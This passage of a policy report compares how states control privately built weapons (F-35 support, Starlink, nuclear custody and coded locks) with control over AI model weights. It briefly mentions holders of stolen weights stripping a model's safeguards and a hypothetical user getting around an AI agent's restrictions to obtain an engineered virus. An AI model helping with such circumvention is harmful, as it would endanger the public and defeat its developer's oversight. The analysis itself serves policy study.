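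F-35 maintainers said they lacked the data to repair significant corrosion without a contractor's help, and that there were too few contractors. The data the programme formally receives is often out of date by the time officials review it, so they pay for access to the contractor's systems to see the current version. At one site, maintainers had so little information that they did not fully understand the aircraft, according to an earlier GAO report quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

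In 2012, the F-35 programme decided that spare parts would belong to the United States whenever they were not installed in an aircraft. But the Pentagon has no complete record of how many parts it has bought or where they are, and contractors manage much of the stock. The contractors' procedures allowed their own staff to transfer government-owned material, which auditors saw as a conflict of interest.

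Acceptance means less now that aircraft can be delivered with unfinished software. When deliveries resumed after the year-long halt, the upgraded F-35s were at first fit only for basic training flights. Air Force officials told GAO that accepting aircraft with unfinished software was one cause of the fall in readiness in 2025. DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, found that no new combat capability reached the F-35 fleet that fiscal year. The government held and owned the jets but still needed the maker to finish them. The state would be in a similar position if a developer kept updating an AI model on government computers.

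The Pentagon could have bought more independence from the makers of its weapons, but it long preferred to let contractors maintain them and so bought less technical data. The Navy's F/A-18 fighter programme later obtained a full package of technical data by negotiating for it along with the last aircraft it ordered, although the maker kept the first right to do some of the work. Officials told GAO that such deals are harder once production has ended, because the government has less to offer. In 2014 GAO recommended a plan for the F-35's data and other intellectual property, and the programme released one in July 2025.

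A House draft of the annual defence bill would make the Pentagon list and price the critical data rights that the F-35 needs, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Wants Pentagon List Of Critical F-35 Technical Data Rights*. In October 2026 the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin announced a ten-year framework for at least 850 more American jets, with spare parts, upgrades and support, according to Military Times' *Pentagon, Lockheed agree to 10-year deal for 850 F-35 jets* (2026). The deal still needs approval and money from Congress. It could get more jets flying by making the supply of parts steadier, but it would also tie the armed services to the same company for another decade.

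### Claims of a remote off-switch

Some people in Europe suspect that the United States can disable exported F-35s remotely. The claim spread in March 2025, after President Trump paused military aid to Ukraine. The Pentagon's F-35 programme office replied on 18 March that "there is no kill switch", and Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch* repeats the statement. Belgium's defence chief said he had no indication that this was possible, and the Swiss defence department said that nobody could block the jets by interfering with their electronics.

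The denials do not prove that there is no kill switch, because all of these parties have an interest in defending the purchase and outsiders cannot inspect the classified software. But nobody has produced evidence of one, and TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* argues that the United States would not need one.

The documented methods are slower. Many of the jet's electronic units are sealed, and foreign operators must send them to approved facilities for repair. ALIS, a computer network that ODIN is replacing, manages spare parts and loads the files that pilots need before a mission. Those files describe enemy air defences so that the aircraft can avoid them, and most foreign operators rely on work at American facilities for them. In Breaking Defense's *No, there's no 'kill switch'* (2025), Stacie Pettyjohn, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security,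 said that jets without updates could still fly but would be much more likely to be shot down. She added that they would not keep flying for long without American maintainers and spare parts.

A foreign buyer's control over its F-35s depends on the terms of sale. Israel negotiated the right to operate its jets outside the network, install its own software and do its own major maintenance, though it still needs parts from abroad. The United States expelled Turkey from the programme in 2019 for buying Russian air-defence missiles, and Turkey never received the jets it had paid for. The American government decided the terms in both cases, so it shares much of the remaining control over foreign buyers' F-35s with the manufacturer.

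Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, suggested in February 2026 that a user could "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone, removing the maker's restrictions on its software. The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be 'Jailbroken'* (2026) noted that outsiders cannot verify this. Its follow-up, *No, You Can't Just 'Jailbreak' the F-35* (2026), cited the aircraft's cryptography and need for support as strict limits; even a successful jailbreak would not supply spare parts.

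Britain's nuclear force has a similar weakness. Britain bought 58 Trident missiles from a stock it shares with the US Navy, and fits them with its own warheads. The missiles return to the US state of Georgia for major maintenance. British governments say the prime minister can order a launch without American permission. But the Trident Commission, an independent cross-party inquiry, concluded in 2014 that if the United States withdrew all cooperation, the force would probably last months rather than years.

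### Starlink near Crimea

A company that rents out a service can withdraw it much faster. Elon Musk's SpaceX owns and runs Starlink, an internet network of thousands of satellites in low orbit. The customer gets a dish and pays for the connection, but SpaceX keeps the satellites, the ground stations and the software that controls where the service works.

SpaceX switched on its Starlink service in Ukraine in February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion began and within hours of a public request from a Ukrainian minister. Ukrainian troops soon relied on it to direct artillery and fly drones. That September, Ukraine sent explosive drone boats towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The boats had no working Starlink connection near the coast, and the attack failed.

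Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, published a year later, originally said that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to extend it to Sevastopol because SpaceX would have been complicit in a major act of war. He later added that American sanctions barred the service in Crimea, and that he would have obeyed a presidential order to provide it. Isaacson then corrected his account, writing that the Ukrainians had mistakenly thought that coverage reached Crimea and that Musk had declined to enable it.

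Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president, blamed Musk for letting the Russian fleet survive to fire missiles at Ukrainian cities. Isaacson's corrected account is more credible than the original because he withdrew the claim of a shutdown, but it relies heavily on Musk's own statements.

In July 2025, Reuters reported a separate incident. Citing three people familiar with the order, it said that Musk had told staff to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counter-offensive, and that troops had lost contact with their drones. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

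Even if Musk's account is entirely right, a private supplier refused a request during a military operation, and Ukraine could do nothing about it in time. Ukraine had the boats and the dishes and every right to decide on the attack, but it had no right over the network and no way to get service where SpaceX would not provide it. A country cut off from F-35 support would at least have some flyable aircraft and a stock of parts for a while.

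The same control has helped Ukraine. In February 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian defence ministry began blocking dishes that were not on an approved list, which cut off many that Russian units had been using.

### Starshield

The Pentagon responded by buying satellite service on its own terms. In June 2023 it confirmed a contract with SpaceX for Starlink in Ukraine but did not publish the details. SpaceX had already announced Starshield, a version of its business for governments, and that September the US Space Force awarded SpaceX a one-year Starshield contract worth up to $70 million. Under that contract, SpaceX provided the service over its existing Starlink satellites, which stayed in its possession.

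A contract of this kind can oblige the company to provide coverage in a particular place and make it liable if it refuses, but the company can still withhold coverage in practice. The parties can also disagree about what the contract requires. In February 2024 Mike Gallagher, who chaired a House committee on China, complained that American troops in Taiwan could not use Starshield, although he understood that the contract required worldwide access. SpaceX answered that it was meeting all its obligations to the government.

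Starshield also includes satellites that SpaceX builds for the government, an arrangement closer to the one at Pantex. In 2025 officials described a planned military communications network called MILNET as government-owned and contractor-operated, with SpaceX staff running the satellites under a Space Force mission director. The state would then own the satellites and have authority over their use, but it would still need SpaceX's staff, or trained replacements, to run them.

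Private production is easiest to combine with state control when the state can separate the company's product from the most dangerous part, receives the product finished and can use it without the maker's help. An ordinary artillery shell comes close to meeting these conditions. Once the shell has been accepted and put in a depot, the army can fire it without the maker's approval, even if the maker no longer exists.

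## How the state holds nuclear weapons and controls their use

In the late 1940s a civilian agency held all of America's atomic bombs, so the armed forces could not use them as freely as artillery shells. The military gradually took custody of the bombs over the next twenty years, while the government developed other ways to stop soldiers from using them without an order.

### Civilian custody

President Truman first restricted the military's use of the bomb in August 1945, just after the attack on Nagasaki. When he learned that the armed forces planned to drop a third bomb on 19 August, he told them not to use another without his explicit approval, according to The Republic of Agora (2025), an online collection of policy papers.

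Congress then had to decide who would run the atomic programme in peacetime. One bill would have left the army in charge. The Manhattan Project's scientists opposed it, and according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, General Groves unintentionally helped them by refusing to give Congress classified information about the bomb. Senator Brien McMahon's rival bill became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission ownership and custody of the weapons. The president could order the commission to hand weapons over to the military for any purpose he thought national defence required.

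The Act did not settle who could order a nuclear attack. In 1948 Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the army, suggested that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, might authorise one, according to a book extract in CrimeReads. But *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, published by The President and the Bomb, explains that custody gave the president control of the weapons' use in practice, because the military could not use weapons it did not possess. That September the National Security Council put in writing that the decision belonged to the president.

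The military had already begun asking for the bombs. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a declassified study by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), covers the dispute year by year. Officers argued that a single chain of command should run from the president to the units that would fight, and that crews could not rely on a weapon they had never handled or repaired. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, refused. The director of Los Alamos supported him, arguing that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain and that scientists needed access to improve them.

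In June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin, and Truman sent bombers to Europe but kept the nuclear bombs in the United States. On 21 July James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, formally asked for custody of the bombs. Truman refused. He had told Forrestal he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. In *Guarding the guardians*, a study of civilian control over nuclear weapons, the political scientist Peter Feaver calls this early policy "assertive control".

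Civilian custody depended on soldiers even then. According to the Pentagon history, the commission had 11 staff at one storage site in about 1950, while the military had about 500, who guarded, inspected and maintained the bombs. The arrangement resembled the one at Pantex today, except that soldiers did the work a contractor does there. Eleven civilians could not have held the site against its own guards, so the commission relied on the military's obedience as well as its own legal position.

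### Bombs without their cores

Early atomic bombs came in two parts that people could store thousands of kilometres apart. The larger was a casing containing high explosive, detonators and electronics. The smaller was a core, or capsule, of plutonium or uranium, which a crew inserted shortly before use. A bomb without its core could still cause an ordinary explosion but not a nuclear one.

In the summer of 1950, after war broke out in Korea, Truman compromised by letting the military store casings in Britain, on Guam and aboard an aircraft carrier while the commission kept the cores in the United States. The cores were light enough for aircraft to deliver quickly in an emergency. The military held most of each bomb, but the commission still had technical control because the bomb could not work without its core.

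In April 1951 Truman approved the first transfer of cores to the military, a small number, and named the Air Force's chief of staff as his personal representative for their custody. Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal, learned of the request indirectly and found that Truman had already decided. The weapons reached Guam that summer. At least one commissioner had come to regard the commission's custody of the weapons as "an empty concept".

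| Date | Change in custody |
|---|---|
| End of 1946 | The commission takes over the whole stockpile from the army |
| Summer 1950 | The military takes bomb casings overseas, without cores |
| June 1951 | The first cores go to the military on Guam |
| June 1953 | Truman's successor, Eisenhower, approves cores to match the casings on ships and at bases under sole American control |
| August 1955 | The commission keeps custody of weapons above 600 kilotons, even at military bases |
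| February 1959 | The military receives custody of all weapons outside the central reserve |
| February–March 1967 | The military receives the reserve as well |

The rule of 1955 applied to weapons at least 40 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The commission posted civilian custodians at military bases to guard the cores, and nobody could insert a core into a weapon unless a custodian approved and was present. The Joint Chiefs complained that this slowed their forces down. If a bomber took off in an emergency with an incomplete weapon, it had to land again before it could attack. Officials also worried that a civilian aboard a warship might reveal what it was carrying. By February 1957 the commission was appointing military officers as its custodians at all these bases, so an officer could be controlling his own service's access to a weapon.

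New designs then eliminated the separate core. In a sealed-pit weapon, the factory permanently encloses the plutonium inside the explosive. Such weapons were quicker to prepare and suited missiles, which had to be ready to fire within minutes. But anyone who possessed one also had all its nuclear material. In place of a removable core, some weapons had a removable arming plug and could not detonate without it. In the 1960s, National Guard units operated some American air-defence sites. The guardsmen were not Defense Department employees and could not have custody of the warhead, so a separate federal detachment controlled access to the plug.

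The stockpile also grew from 13 weapons in 1947 to 12,305 in 1959, which made it hard for a small civilian staff to control. The commission gave up the reserve in 1967, mainly for the sake of speed. The Pentagon history concludes that civilian custody of warheads on missiles and alert bombers would have seriously weakened the force.

Critics in Congress saw the transfers as an erosion of civilian control. Roswell Gilpatrick, the deputy secretary of defense, denied this in 1961, and he had a point, since the president and the secretary of defense are civilians too. But the commission could delay a transfer. Eisenhower ordered one in his last days in office, and in February 1961 the commission's acting chairman held it up so that President Kennedy could review it. Kennedy let most of the transfer go ahead in May but allowed no additional weapons for allied forces. Once the military had every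 finished weapon, no civilian agency outside the Pentagon could cause such a delay.

### Two people, screened staff and one president

The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or certain parts of its control equipment. At least two authorised people must be present, each able to recognise a wrong or forbidden action by the other. To launch a Minuteman missile, two officers in an underground control centre must act at almost the same time, using controls too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in another centre must normally do the same.

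The rule divides possession and technical control among individuals, so that one person who is deranged, careless or under threat cannot use a weapon alone. It does much less to stop two people working together, or a whole unit following a rebellious commander.

Screening reduces the chance that such people will meet at the same post. Since the 1960s the Pentagon has run a Personnel Reliability Program for staff who work with nuclear weapons. Supervisors and doctors check a person's record, health, drinking and drug use, then keep watching and can withdraw access at any time. In the mid-1970s the services removed about 5,000 people a year, out of roughly 120,000. Rank or employment alone doesn't entitle a person to handle a weapon, and even a qualified technician must pass the checks. Screening guards against insiders, but a person can hide a problem or develop one after the check.

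Only the president has the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. An aide stays near the president with a case of war plans and communications equipment, and the president carries a card of codes to prove his or her identity. To order an attack, the president contacts a military command centre and reads out the right code. Officers there confirm it and send a coded order to the crews, who check it against their own codes. No law requires the president to get agreement from Congress, the vice-president or the secretary of defense.

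Only the US president can order the use of nuclear weapons, although the armed forces now have custody and possession of them. This guards against a general starting a nuclear war, but not against a president who is reckless or unwell. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. An officer may refuse an illegal order, but a missile crew has minutes to act and can check only whether the codes match.

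The president's control has not always been complete. In 1956, according to the Pentagon history, Eisenhower gave advance authority to use nuclear weapons in the air defence of the United States. He worried that bombers might arrive before anyone could reach him. Stricter control over use makes an attack on the president or on communications more likely to prevent a response.

### American bombs on allied aircraft

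In December 1957 NATO leaders decided to stock American nuclear warheads in Europe for allied forces to use in a war. The ban on companies possessing atomic weapons also applies to foreign governments, so the plan depended on allies storing the warheads and preparing to use them without legally possessing them.

American officials described the arrangement as "custody", a word that did not appear in the Atomic Energy Act. The allied country would provide the storage site and its outer guards. An American detachment would control access so closely that anyone without authorisation would have to use force to get the weapon. Members of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy objected that the Pentagon was replacing the law's word, "possession", with a looser one.

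The difference was small for slower weapons. The American detachment kept an Honest John rocket's warhead in storage and, even after fitting it to the rocket, kept the arming plug or core until a release order arrived. For Nike Hercules, an anti-aircraft missile that had to stand ready on its launcher, Americans kept the warhead's arming plug and the parts that ignited the motor, and controlled the firing console.

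The larger Thor and Jupiter missiles had no vital part that a custodian could remove without delaying a launch too much, so they used two keys instead. An allied officer held one and an American officer the other, and both had to turn their keys to launch the missile. The Pentagon maintained that the American key amounted to full possession of the warhead. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, answered that two keys meant joint control.

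Aircraft posed the most difficult custody problem. By 1960 some allied squadrons kept two aircraft ready to leave within 15 minutes, with complete American bombs attached and allied pilots on duty. Congressman Chet Holifield thought the United States kept custody while an aircraft was under guard on the ground, but lost it when the aircraft took off. Anderson thought the United States lost exclusive custody earlier, when the bomb was attached to the aircraft. The State and Defense Departments disagreed with both men.

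Holifield led members of the committee on a tour of the bases in late 1960. At a German airfield they found a young American sentry with a rifle standing beside an armed aircraft. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to take off without permission. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist travelling with the group, told the sentry to shoot the bomb instead.

The committee reported to Kennedy early in 1961 that the departments had not complied with the intent of the law. According to a briefing republished by OpEdNews, its members questioned whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of the bombs. Their concern seems justified, because the allied government owned the aircraft and employed the pilot, and at the critical moment American custody depended on one sentry's willingness to fire. The committee recommended coded locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO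 Europe.

### Coded locks

Kennedy ordered the locks, which became known as permissive action links, on 6 June 1962 in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). The order covered weapons for American forces in NATO as well as those for allies. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, estimated in an attached memo that the work would cost about $23 million and finish by August 1964.

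Weapons designers had produced two main types of lock. Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock, which kept the weapon inoperable until someone entered a preset number. Some older bombs would get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. Engineers had no lock ready for the Davy Crockett, a very small battlefield weapon that soldiers might carry close to the enemy.

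The lock separates technical control from possession. An allied pilot could have the bomb on his aircraft, and an American guard could stand beside it, but neither could detonate it without a code held by a higher headquarters. Bellovin (2004), a computer security researcher, lists allies, enemy countries, terrorists and rogue or pressured American troops among those the locks guard against, and says that concern about allies was the original motive.

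Wiesner thought the locks would probably give decisive protection against a single disturbed person and would deter troops from unauthorised use in a crisis. But they could not ensure that a weapon would stay unusable after an organised group or a foreign power seized it. That would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock, and engineers had not yet developed one.

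He also noted that commanders could hold the code at any level. They could even give it to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would make the weapon as quick to use as before. How much a lock restricts use therefore depends on the rules for distributing its code.

Many officers resisted the locks because they feared that a missing code or a failed device would leave their weapons useless in a war. Some accepted them after seeing that locked weapons could leave storage in a crisis with less risk of misuse. Installation was slow. When Greece and Turkey, both NATO members, came into conflict over Cyprus in 1974, the American defence secretary learned that many of the weapons in the region had no locks. In 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks.

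The Navy did not put the locks on its submarine missiles. It argued that foreign troops were unlikely to capture a submarine at sea, and that a crew might be unable to receive a code after an attack on the United States. It relied instead on keys and on procedures that involved much of the crew. It did not add a system requiring a code from outside the submarine until the 1990s.

The well-known story that the Air Force defeated its own safeguard by setting the launch code for Minuteman missiles to eight zeros is poor evidence about the locks on weapons in Europe. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, told the story in 2004, and the Air Force later denied it. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, points out that Blair had confused the locks inside warheads with the separate systems that control the launch. This correction doesn't settle whether the missiles had such a code.

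A trained person with enough time could also have wired around some early locks. Designers later buried the lock deep inside the weapon and limited the number of wrong guesses. In some designs, too many wrong codes or an attempt to break in disables the weapon until a factory rebuilds it. The newest known type accepts a 12-digit code, which allows a trillion combinations.

Some specialists have claimed that even a national weapons laboratory with the drawings could not detonate one of these weapons without the code. Outsiders cannot test that claim, because the designs are secret. A thief with enough expertise might not need to open the lock, because even a disabled warhead contains plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a state could try to build into a weapon of its own. The lock gives the owner time to recover a stolen weapon.

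### Agreement from both sides

The United States keeps roughly 100 nuclear bombs in Europe, according to independent estimates, at bases in countries such as Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. The bombs are normally stored under American guard in vaults beneath the floors of aircraft shelters. The table shows how the five powers are divided when a bomb is in its vault and an allied aircraft is ready to carry it.

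| Power | American bomb | Allied aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Title | United States | Allied country |
| Possession | American unit, on an allied base | Allied air force |
| Custody | American unit | Allied air force |
| Technical control | United States, through the codes | Allied pilots and ground crew |
| Use authority | American president | Allied government |

Using the bomb this way would require the American president to order its release and the allied government to send its aircraft. The allied pilot would have a usable weapon only after American staff had unlocked the bomb and handed it over. NATO's procedure also calls for approval by its Nuclear Planning Group, a committee of member governments, and authorisation from both the American president and the British prime minister.

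The United States and the ally can each refuse to do their part, but if the ally refuses, the United States could still remove the bomb and send it on an American aircraft, though this might do great political damage. The ally could not use the bomb on its own unless it seized the weapon and defeated the lock.

American custody still relies on the host country's cooperation. During the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016, the Turkish authorities cut off outside power to Incirlik air base, where the United States was believed to store about 50 bombs, and arrested the base's Turkish commander. Nobody is known to have threatened the weapons, but the small American force there could not have held out indefinitely against the Turkish army. The locks and vaults would have given Washington time to negotiate or send help.

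### Why custody was workable

Civilian custody was practical at first because there were only 13 bombs at a few sites, so a president could personally decide where each one went. Custody later worked on a far larger scale. The Pentagon stationed bombs in 27 countries and territories during the Cold War, according to the National Security Archive's *United States Secretly Deployed Nuclear Bombs In 27 Countries and Territories* (1999), and in 1966 its planners expected a total stockpile of nearly 32,000. A stockpile of that size was still small enough for every weapon to have a serial number, a recorded location and a guard.

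A count of nuclear weapons is reliable only when people check what they are counting. In August 2007 an Air Force crew in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana, and nobody noticed for about 36 hours. But each warhead could be in only one place at a time, so the Air Force could recover all six and correct its records.

Warheads are also extremely hard to copy. Someone with the complete drawings would still need plutonium or enriched uranium, which only a few states can make in quantity. A thief who stole a warhead would therefore have only that one weapon, and the owner could notice it was missing and search for it. Coded or shared-key control of AI weights would not have this advantage, because a thief could copy the weights and leave the originals in place.

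The removable core was the simplest safeguard, because cores were scarce and the weapon would not work without one. A soldier with only a casing could not make a core in a workshop, and the commission could check whether each core was still in its store. A code is easier to send than a core, but it can leak without anything going missing. A code controls a warhead only because the lock is built into the weapon, so someone holding the weapon cannot easily remove the lock.

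## Whether holding a model's weights amounts to holding a weapon

A file of model weights normally has no equivalent of a warhead's built-in lock. In March 2026, during the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, two American commentators argued that no state would let a private company keep independent control of something powerful enough to rival its armed forces. Neither set the argument out in steps, but its strictest form has three premises and a conclusion:

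1. The weights of a sufficiently capable AI model give whoever holds them decisive force.
2. A company that trains such a model must hold its weights.
3. No private party may hold decisive force.
4. Therefore a state cannot tolerate private companies training such models.

"Decisive force" could mean enough power to defeat the state's armed forces, or only enough to do enormous harm that those forces could not prevent. A company with one nuclear bomb could not defeat the US military, but it could destroy a city, and no government would accept a company having that power either.

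The conclusion is about training, so better terms of sale would not address it. Even if a company let the military use its model for any purpose, the company would still have its own copy.

### Thompson's and Smith's versions

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared AI to nuclear weapons. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, asked what would follow if the comparison were literally true. He wrote that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and then tried to dictate terms to the American military, the United States would have every incentive to destroy that company. He thinks international law ultimately depends on power, and notes that the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea. He argues that Anthropic is building a power base that might rival the military's, to the extent that AI reaches the level of nuclear weapons.

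Thompson saw only two possible outcomes. Anthropic could accept a subordinate position and leave decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the president, or the government would destroy the company or remove Amodei. He made this conditional on AI becoming powerful enough to rival the US military. In the passage of his essay that Gruber (2026), a technology writer, reproduces, Thompson says current models are "obviously not yet so powerful". But he points out that nobody has argued more loudly than Amodei that AI is heading that way.

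Noah Smith, an economics writer, took up the argument in Noahpinion a few days later and based it on the state's monopoly on force. He argues that if a private militia can beat the army, the government can no longer make laws, keep the public safe or carry out what voters want. He says this is why Americans may own a gun but not a tank with a working main gun.

Smith then imagines that only Anthropic builds a superintelligence and that it obeys its owner. Amodei would in effect be "the Emperor of Earth", whether or not he wanted to be. If several companies succeeded, their chief executives would be warlords, with every existing government subordinate to them. Smith dislikes the administration's methods and likes Anthropic's staff, but he thinks any state will try in some way to seize control of the most advanced AI once it seems likely to become a weapon of mass destruction.

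Both men are therefore writing mainly about models that do not exist yet. Whether their argument applies to a particular model depends on how much its holder could do with it.

### A model on eight chips

Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, is a convenient example because its size is public. According to Mistral (2026), it has 1.05 trillion parameters, which are the individual numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, they take up about 1.05 terabytes, so the whole model fits on a portable drive. A network connection that carries 10 gigabits a second would copy it in about 14 minutes:

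1.05 trillion bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 840 seconds

To run the model at a useful speed, an operator has to load all the weights into the fast memory of specialised chips. NVIDIA lists its H200 data-centre chip as having 141 gigabytes of memory. A typical server has eight of these chips, with 1,128 gigabytes in total. The weights just fit, leaving 78 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. Such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars, which a medium-sized company or a rich individual could afford. Most American developers don't publish the sizes of their leading models, and some may be much larger than this one.

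One server could not run a military campaign. The holder might want 100,000 agents, which are copies of the model that each carry out a task with software tools. The server's eight chips can together read their memory at 38.4 terabytes a second, so reading all the weights once takes about 27 milliseconds. A busy server has to read nearly all of them each time it adds one token (a word or part of a word) to every task it is running, so each task advances by at most about 37 tokens a second.

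If each task also needs one gigabyte of the spare memory, the server can run 78 tasks at once. To run 100,000 at once, the holder would need about 1,300 servers with more than 10,000 chips, which would draw about 7 megawatts before cooling. These figures are rough, because engineers can improve on them and long tasks need more memory. But an operation of this size needs a guarded building with a large power supply and maintenance staff, which a thief with a portable drive does not have.

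To attack a computer network, the agents would also need a route into it and some knowledge of what is worth attacking there. An agent can design a better drone, but somebody still has to build thousands of them, and troops have to know where to send them. Armed forces already have factories, intelligence services and trained people, so a capable model would probably add more to a state's power than to a company's or a criminal group's with the same weights.

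Scientific discovery might be a cheaper way to acquire force. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), an analysis by Los Alamos staff and a guest scientist there, compares two ways of looking for a new method of breaking codes. Half a dozen mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, might produce one promising idea a year, at a cost of perhaps a million dollars. An AI system could generate and test a thousand candidate methods in minutes for a few hundred dollars, and although nearly all would fail, the searcher needs only one that works.

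This works for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as code-breaking and, according to the Los Alamos analysis, finding new ways to detect submarines. One such discovery could matter a great deal in a war, and making it might not take many agents. Even so, Generous and colleagues expect strategic advantage to depend less on scarce experts and more on plentiful computing power and energy, which favours governments and very large companies.

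In November 2025 they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They took little comfort from this, because a country that had made one would keep it secret. They added that no theory predicts what 100,000 agents on a supercomputer might discover, and that the only way to find out is to try. Models have since become more capable, especially at breaking into computer systems. But Thompson still seems right to have conceded, in March 2026, that a file of weights does not by itself give anyone the power to defeat the US military.

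### What a customer cannot do

Someone who holds a model's weights has much more freedom than a customer, whom the developer can refuse or cut off. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, the holder can use, modify and misuse the model without its developer's oversight.

A person who has a model's weights can copy them, run as many copies as their chips allow, and keep using them after the developer has withdrawn the model or gone out of business. They can retrain the model for a task its developer refuses to support. They can also remove the safeguards and, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns, distribute an unrestricted version on a large scale.

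Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 show how much a customer's power depends on the developer's choices. They are the same model with two levels of safeguards, and Mythos has the looser ones. The model may refuse a Fable customer's request that it would carry out for a Mythos customer. Anthropic has the weights, so it can run the model at either level or without safeguards, and anyone who stole the weights could do the same.

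In some cases, though not all, stealing a model's weights would also let the thief use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes an earlier study by Nevo and colleagues, who said that weights deserve special protection because they combine the results of costly computing, data collection and research.

But customers can be dangerous too. In the second half of his Noahpinion essay, Smith worries about ordinary people with AI agents, imagining an angry teenager who gets around an agent's restrictions and has it obtain an engineered virus for him. The teenager never holds the weights, so if Smith is right about what agents will soon be able to do, access to a model could be enough to give someone a weapon. The developer's possession of the weights would then be partly a safeguard, because it lets the developer watch for such customers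 and stop them.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that publishing the weights of a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower. Terrorists as well as governments would get the model, and no one could take it back. On that view, the weights are much safer with a company that guards them well than with the general public, whether or not the state should take custody of them.

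### Weights and warheads compared

Weights differ from warheads in several ways that affect whether the same rules could work for both.

| | Nuclear warhead | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Needs scarce material and specialised factories | Takes minutes and leaves the original in place |
| Purpose | A nuclear explosion | Any task the model can do, from translation to attacks on computers |
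| Separability | Crews can remove it from its missile or aircraft | Civilian and military tasks use the same numbers |
| Ageing | Stays useful for decades with maintenance | The file lasts, but better models may overtake it within months |

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares training a model with enriching uranium, since both need large, costly facilities that a government could watch. But it finds no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of weights. Access to a bomb's design has often not been enough for a country to build the bomb. Weights are as easy to copy as a design, but as with enriched uranium, the expensive work has already been done.

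The state could ban private possession of warheads at almost no cost to the economy because a warhead has a single purpose. If the state took away a leading model's weights, customers would lose the programming assistant, translator and research tool they pay for.

The state can keep a warhead separate from the missile a company builds to carry it, but a developer cannot remove the military part of a model and deliver only that to the government. A model that can find a flaw in a program so that its owner can repair it can usually find the same flaw for an attacker. A developer can teach the model to refuse the attacker, or try to leave dangerous material out of the training data, but it cannot remove the model's programming skill and store it separately.

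Age also affects warheads and model weights very differently. The W88 warhead entered service around 1990 and could still destroy a city. In 2006 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, judged that the plutonium in most types of warhead would last at least a century. Warheads need maintenance, including regular replacement of tritium, a radioactive gas that strengthens the explosion. But their design can change slowly, and even modest changes typically take a decade, according to Generous and colleagues.

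A file of weights does not decay, so in 30 years it would still work as it does today on suitable computers. But the holder's advantage over others shrinks much sooner. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, found that the lead in capability changed hands about every seven weeks. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, publicly released models catch up with closed ones in a few months.

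A thief who stole the world's best model would therefore probably have an ordinary one within a year. The frequent changes of lead are also evidence against Smith's emperor so far, because no company has stayed ahead long enough to turn its lead into lasting power. That may not continue, since a company whose model greatly sped up AI research might pull away from the rest. Epoch's finding also concerns general capability, and a small lead there could still matter a great deal in one military task.

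An old model can still be dangerous, depending on what it can do. A model that is good at finding flaws in software becomes less useful to an attacker as the software's owners use newer models to find and repair those flaws. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would stay dangerous for as long as people had no defence against the disease. Its holder would only need a model capable enough to help make the weapon, even if better models existed.

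### The ability to train the next model

If a set of weights gives a developer an advantage for only months, the ability to produce another set may be the more durable asset. That ability depends on researchers who know the methods, a large supply of chips and electricity, training data, and investors or customers who will pay for them. If a government confiscated every copy of a company's best model but left the company otherwise alone, the company might have a comparable model again within a year. If the government took the staff and chips instead, the company would still have its model, but nobody could keep it up to date.

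The nuclear laboratories similarly depend on people. When Los Alamos changes operator, the government needs to keep the physicists as well as the weapon designs, because the physicists know how to make new designs.

*AI Security Priorities* treats the weights themselves as more important. It describes them as the end product of a developer's whole investment and warns that an adversary who stole them could wipe out what may be years of technological advantage. That seems too strong if the developer's lead is only weeks or months, although a country well behind the leaders could gain much more than a close rival. Even that country's gain would fade unless it could train a successor model. *Superintelligence Strategy* counts research ideas alongside weights as the core information that developers must protect, and those ideas would help a thief train a successor.

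The distinction between a model and the ability to build its successor may not last. Developers already use their models to write software and run experiments for the next generation. If a model could eventually do nearly all of that work, anyone with a copy of it and enough chips could train the next one. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and Smith mentions it as a goal of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

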